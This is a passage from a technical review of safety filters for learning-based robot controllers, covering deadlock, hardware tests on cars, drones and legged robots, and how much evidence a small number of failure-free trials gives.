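Another driver can hit even a stationary robot, so the designer may have to settle for a weaker guarantee, such as that the robot will be at rest before any collision. Conformal margins, as used for pedestrians, permit less cautious plans but depend on people behaving as they did in the recorded data.

Worst-case assumptions can be too strict even when the agents work together. In one test from *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025), a worst-case filter usually had no solution once an agent came close to a constraint boundary.

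Another option is to use communication only during training. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) uses a central barrier-function filter to correct the agents while they learn. They also learn how to act in artificially generated near-collisions. After training, the agents run on local observations without the filter, so nothing checks their commands if they have learned the wrong response.

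### Deadlock

In a deadlock, every agent is safe but none makes progress. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, and both policies keep commanding forward motion. Standing still satisfies every constraint, so the filters always have a solution. They never make either robot back up, because that would change its command more than stopping would.

A single drone can also get stuck among fixed obstacles. When Safaoui and colleagues tested one filtered drone from a grid of 10,000 starting positions, it failed to reach its target within 80 seconds in less than 2 percent of cases. In the flights with six drones, one drone typically got stuck between two obstacles when the simple controller replaced the learned policy. They report that a small disturbance usually frees a stuck drone, but leave formal methods for preventing deadlock to future work.

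A small disturbance does not help in the corridor, where one robot has to reverse. A planner above the filters could decide which robot has priority and send the other back to a wider place. The filters would still check every command, so a poor decision could waste time but would not cause a collision as long as the filters' assumptions hold.

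## Tests on cars, drones and legged robots

Researchers have tested most predictive safety filters only in simulation, where they can choose how far the filter's model differs from the simulated machine. On a physical machine, worn tyres, late measurements and gusts add errors that researchers don't control. In 2023, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper that reported testing a predictive safety filter on a real robot, a miniature racing car.

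### A miniature racing car

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* used a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 0.80 metres wide. A motion-capture system measured the car's position and heading, and a Kalman filter estimated the rest of its state. A laptop solved the planning problem 80 times a second. Each plan had a horizon of 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds.

In the first experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick. While the driver steered sensibly, the filter applied commands close to the driver's own. The driver then deliberately failed to turn into corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter changed both the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed on the track throughout the published lap.

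In the second experiment, a neural network learned to race by imitating an expert, which was itself a predictive controller. Tearle and colleagues used an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation):

1. The network learns from a recording of the expert's driving.
2. The network drives the real car, with the filter switched on.
3. The expert calculates what it would have done in each state the network visited.
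4. The network trains on the enlarged data set and drives again.

The expert runs after the drive, so it can plan further ahead than it could in real time. Training the network this way also avoids the aliasing problem of reinforcement learning, because the training target is the expert's command, which does not depend on what the filter applied.

In the first episode, the network steered to cut corners, and the filter intervened at several places on the track. By the fourth or fifth episode (the text and the figure caption disagree), the car followed a more consistent line, close to the expert's, with almost no major interventions. Tearle and colleagues show this with coloured trajectories but give no counts, so the size of the drop in interventions is unknown. They also don't report any laps that the trained network drove without the filter.

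The car experiments are good evidence that the filter can work on a fast, strongly nonlinear machine, but they do not establish a hard guarantee, because they did not meet several conditions of the safety theorem. Nobody had proved that the terminal set was invariant. The track limits and the terminal constraint were soft, so the optimization had a solution even when the car could not avoid leaving the track. The solver performed only one round per control period, and the plans had no margin for model error. The track limits applied only to the car's two front corners, so the rear could slide over the edge without violating a constraint in the plan.

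### Full-size cars

Recent safety filters tested on full-size cars use learned safety functions instead of planning a backup trajectory during the drive. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to approximate a reachability value function for a car with eight state variables. A quadratic program then changes the driver's steering and motor commands as little as the function allows. Because the prediction takes place during training, each decision on the road takes about 3 milliseconds to compute.

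A human driver tried to race the car around an oval with 20-metre straights and bends with a 12-metre radius. The filter let the car reach 13.5 metres per second on the straights and slowed it to 9.7 before the bends. The filter also changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. The car stayed within the road edges throughout. At one bend the driver steered too little, and in a simulation without the filter, the driver's commands took the car off the track.

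Dallas and colleagues do not say how many laps the driver completed. Their simulations show that the learned function can be wrong. Failure rates ranged from 66 percent for a network with little training to 8 percent after longer training on better-chosen data.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained one network for many tracks and levels of grip. At each step, their filter tests 129 candidate inputs against a barrier condition and applies the passing input closest to the driver's command. If none passes, a learned recovery policy takes over.

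The filter was tested on a full-size car with an autonomous racing controller and with a professional driver told to approach the boundary. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session, with accelerations of nearly 1 g. However, the constraint applies to the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without violating it. The filter also needs a value for the road's grip, and if that value is too high, it treats some unrecoverable states as safe. Sahin and colleagues describe their learned safe set as uncertified and treat formal verification as a separate problem.

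The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent evidence. No published study appears to have used a full-size car to test a safety filter that optimizes a backup plan at every step, although one may exist.

A filter's effect on people is easier to measure in a simulator. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a large user study in a racing simulator that compared two driver-assistance filters with no filter. The researchers told every participant, including those who drove without a filter, that they might receive assistance. This helps separate the filter's effect from the effects of practice and of believing that a computer is helping. The tests on real cars did not attempt to separate these effects.

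### Chattering and the multi-step filter

When a drone's controller keeps steering it towards a position limit, a standard filter allows the commands until the next one would leave no backup plan. The filter then makes a large correction, which can push the drone back from the limit. This leaves more room ahead, so the filter allows the next command and the drone approaches the limit again, resulting in chattering.

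Chattering can make the flight rough and undermine the safety guarantee. Engineers measure the model's error during test flights, but rapidly changing inputs may produce larger errors than any they measured. The filter's margins may then be too small when the drone is near a limit.

The multi-step filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalizes the expected corrections over M steps, which reduces chattering by making the filter correct earlier and more gently. Later corrections get less weight, and with M = 10 the last one has about 23 percent of the weight of the current one.

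The first test of the multi-step filter used a simulated cart that had to follow a moving target while keeping a pole within 9.2 degrees of upright. The filter reduced the input's rate of change by up to 73 percent compared with the one-step filter. The model was almost exact in this test, so model error cannot explain the one-step filter's chattering.

The simulation is weak evidence of how often either filter fails, because the researchers kept only starting states from which the one-step filter could satisfy the constraints. They used ten such states for each of three controllers, including two they had trained by reinforcement learning.

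They then flew a real Crazyflie 2.0 drone back and forth along a line. The target moved 1.5 metres to each side, but the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres of the centre and below 0.5 metres per second. The commands came from a simple linear controller that violated both limits without a filter. They tested five versions of the filter, each on five flights of about 20 seconds.

With M = 10, the drone's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 centimetres to 3.6, and the largest correction fell from 0.46 metres to 0.30. The overall rate of change of the input fell by 80 percent but was still more than twice that of the unfiltered controller.

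The drone stayed far from its position limits, partly because the model was much less accurate than in simulation and the filter kept a large margin. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the error bound to the largest error seen in their identification flights. The theorem requires that no future error exceed this bound, which a finite set of flights cannot prove.

Later tests used Crazyflie drones too, including the flights by agents trained behind a filter and those with six drones under a central filter.

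### Why legged robots are harder

A walking robot's dynamics change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. A four-legged robot has 16 possible combinations of feet on and off the ground, and its velocity changes almost instantly when a foot lands. A small change to a plan can determine whether a foot lands or misses, which makes the optimization hard for solvers that rely on derivatives.

The terminal set is also harder for a legged robot to reach. A car can brake from any point on a straight road, but a robot in mid-stride may fall if its legs stop moving. Its backup plan therefore has to place the feet, absorb the remaining motion and end in a stable stance.

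Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, avoid the constrained optimization by simulating one possible future. Before the robot runs, they train two neural networks against each other in a physics simulator. One tries to keep the robot from falling, and the other tries to make it fall by pushing its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. The filter then works as follows:

1. It simulates the walking policy's next action, followed by the learned safety policy, while the adversary pushes the robot.
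2. If the simulated robot reaches a low, four-footed stance within 3 seconds without falling, the filter lets the walking policy continue.
3. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

This resembles model predictive shielding with an added adversary. If the simulator is accurate, a simulated fall proves that some permitted push would make the robot fall if the filter let the command through and then relied on its safety policy. A simulated success is weaker evidence, because the adversary may have missed a more damaging push.

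The stance serves the same purpose as a terminal safe set. In simulation, the filter prevented every fall even with a horizon of only 10 steps, because it intervened whenever the robot could not reach the stance in time. A version that only checked for falls within the horizon had more failures than the unfiltered walking policy when the horizon was short.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two four-legged robots. The table gives the results for the first, the Ghost Robotics S40, as it walked while someone pulled it with a rope, and then as it walked over uneven ground. The middle column gives the results for a filter that uses a learned value function instead of a simulation.

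| | Gameplay filter | Value-function filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rope: pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Uneven ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Uneven ground: average time to the goal in safe runs | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

The robot fell in three runs with the gameplay filter. In each, the pull peaked above the 50 newtons used in training, although in one it reached only 52.7. The ten safe runs on uneven ground are encouraging because the training had not included such ground, but the robot took about 2.5 times as long as it did without a filter.

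The second robot, a Unitree Go2, stayed up in eight of ten runs with the filter and in seven of ten with the manufacturer's walking controller. A difference of one run is too small to show that either is better. Nguyen and colleagues also warn against detailed comparisons, because nobody could reproduce the pulls exactly.

In a much harder simulated test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically against the finished filter. The robot avoided falling in only 3 percent of 1,000 runs, compared with 84 to 89 percent under random forces. A person pulling a rope by hand is unlikely to produce the pushes that a trained adversary does. The researchers say the method should not be relied on alone in a truly safety-critical system.

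Other teams have tested learned filters on similar robots. *MAGICS* (2024) adds a proof that the adversarial training converges and reports better results than an earlier learned controller in simulation and on hardware. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) tests a filter on a Unitree Go1 with several walking controllers and obstacles that the robot had not encountered before.

In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. The filter required the robot to land safely and stay safe afterwards. A comparison filter that only required it to reach the far side often got it across, but left it vulnerable to falling as it landed. A predictive filter solves the same problem with an invariant terminal set.

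None of these legged-robot filters optimizes a constrained backup plan at every step. There appears to be no published hardware test from 2025 or 2026 of a filter that does so on a quadruped or humanoid, though a less prominent one may exist.

### How much a run without failures proves

The table compares four of the hardware tests. The full-size car is the one on the oval.

| | Miniature car | Full-size car | Drone | Legged robots |
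|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Motion capture | Satellite positioning and motion sensors | Motion capture | Onboard motion and joint sensors |
| Model | Nonlinear, 6 state variables | Nonlinear, 8 state variables | Linear, 2 state variables | Physics simulator, 36 state variables |
| Look-ahead while running | 0.75 s | None, learned beforehand | 0.4 s | 3 s |
| Decisions | 80 per second | About 3 ms each | 25 per second | About 3.5 per second |
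| Computer | Laptop | Onboard | Not stated | Off-board, one processor core |
| Proposed commands | Human, then neural network | Human | Linear controller | Hand-designed walking policy |
| Filtered runs | No count given | No count given | 25 | 30 |
| Failures | None reported | None reported | None reported | 5 runs with a fall |
| Main gap in the guarantee | Soft constraints, no error margin | Unverified neural network | Error bound only measured | Adversary may not be the worst case |

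The miniature car and the drone relied on indoor tracking, which gives far better position measurements than most robots have outdoors. The full-size cars drove on closed courses, and their filters had the locations of the boundaries. The legged robots' filters received no camera images. None of these tests therefore shows how a filter performs when its sensors miss an obstacle.

A few runs without a failure are weak evidence that failures are rare. If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. This probability is at least 5 percent only if p is at most about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper bound on p with 95 percent confidence. When n is small, 3/n is slightly higher than the exact bound.

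For the ten safe runs on uneven ground, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is 30 percent using the 3/n approximation and 26 percent when calculated exactly. If all 25 filtered drone flights were free of violations, the 3/n bound would be 12 percent, but this treats five versions of the filter as one. With only the five flights for M = 10, the exact bound would be 45 percent.

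Counting time steps instead of flights does not improve the result. The 25 flights contain about 12,400 steps, so the bound would be 0.024 percent per step. Over the 497 steps of a flight, that again adds up to about 12 percent. The steps are also far from independent. Repeated laps by the same driver on the same tyres and track are not independent either, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

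A small trial can still show that a filter helps. In the rope test, the S40 avoided falling in seven of ten runs with the gameplay filter and in none of ten without it. If the filter had made no difference, the chance that all seven safe runs would be in the filtered group is about 0.15 percent. This assumes that the pulls were comparable, which the researchers could not ensure.

Showing that a drone fails in fewer than one flight in 1,000 would require about 3,000 independent flights without a failure. At 20 seconds each, those flights would take nearly 17 hours. The result would apply only to the conditions in those flights, and changing the controller or the filter would mean repeating the tests.
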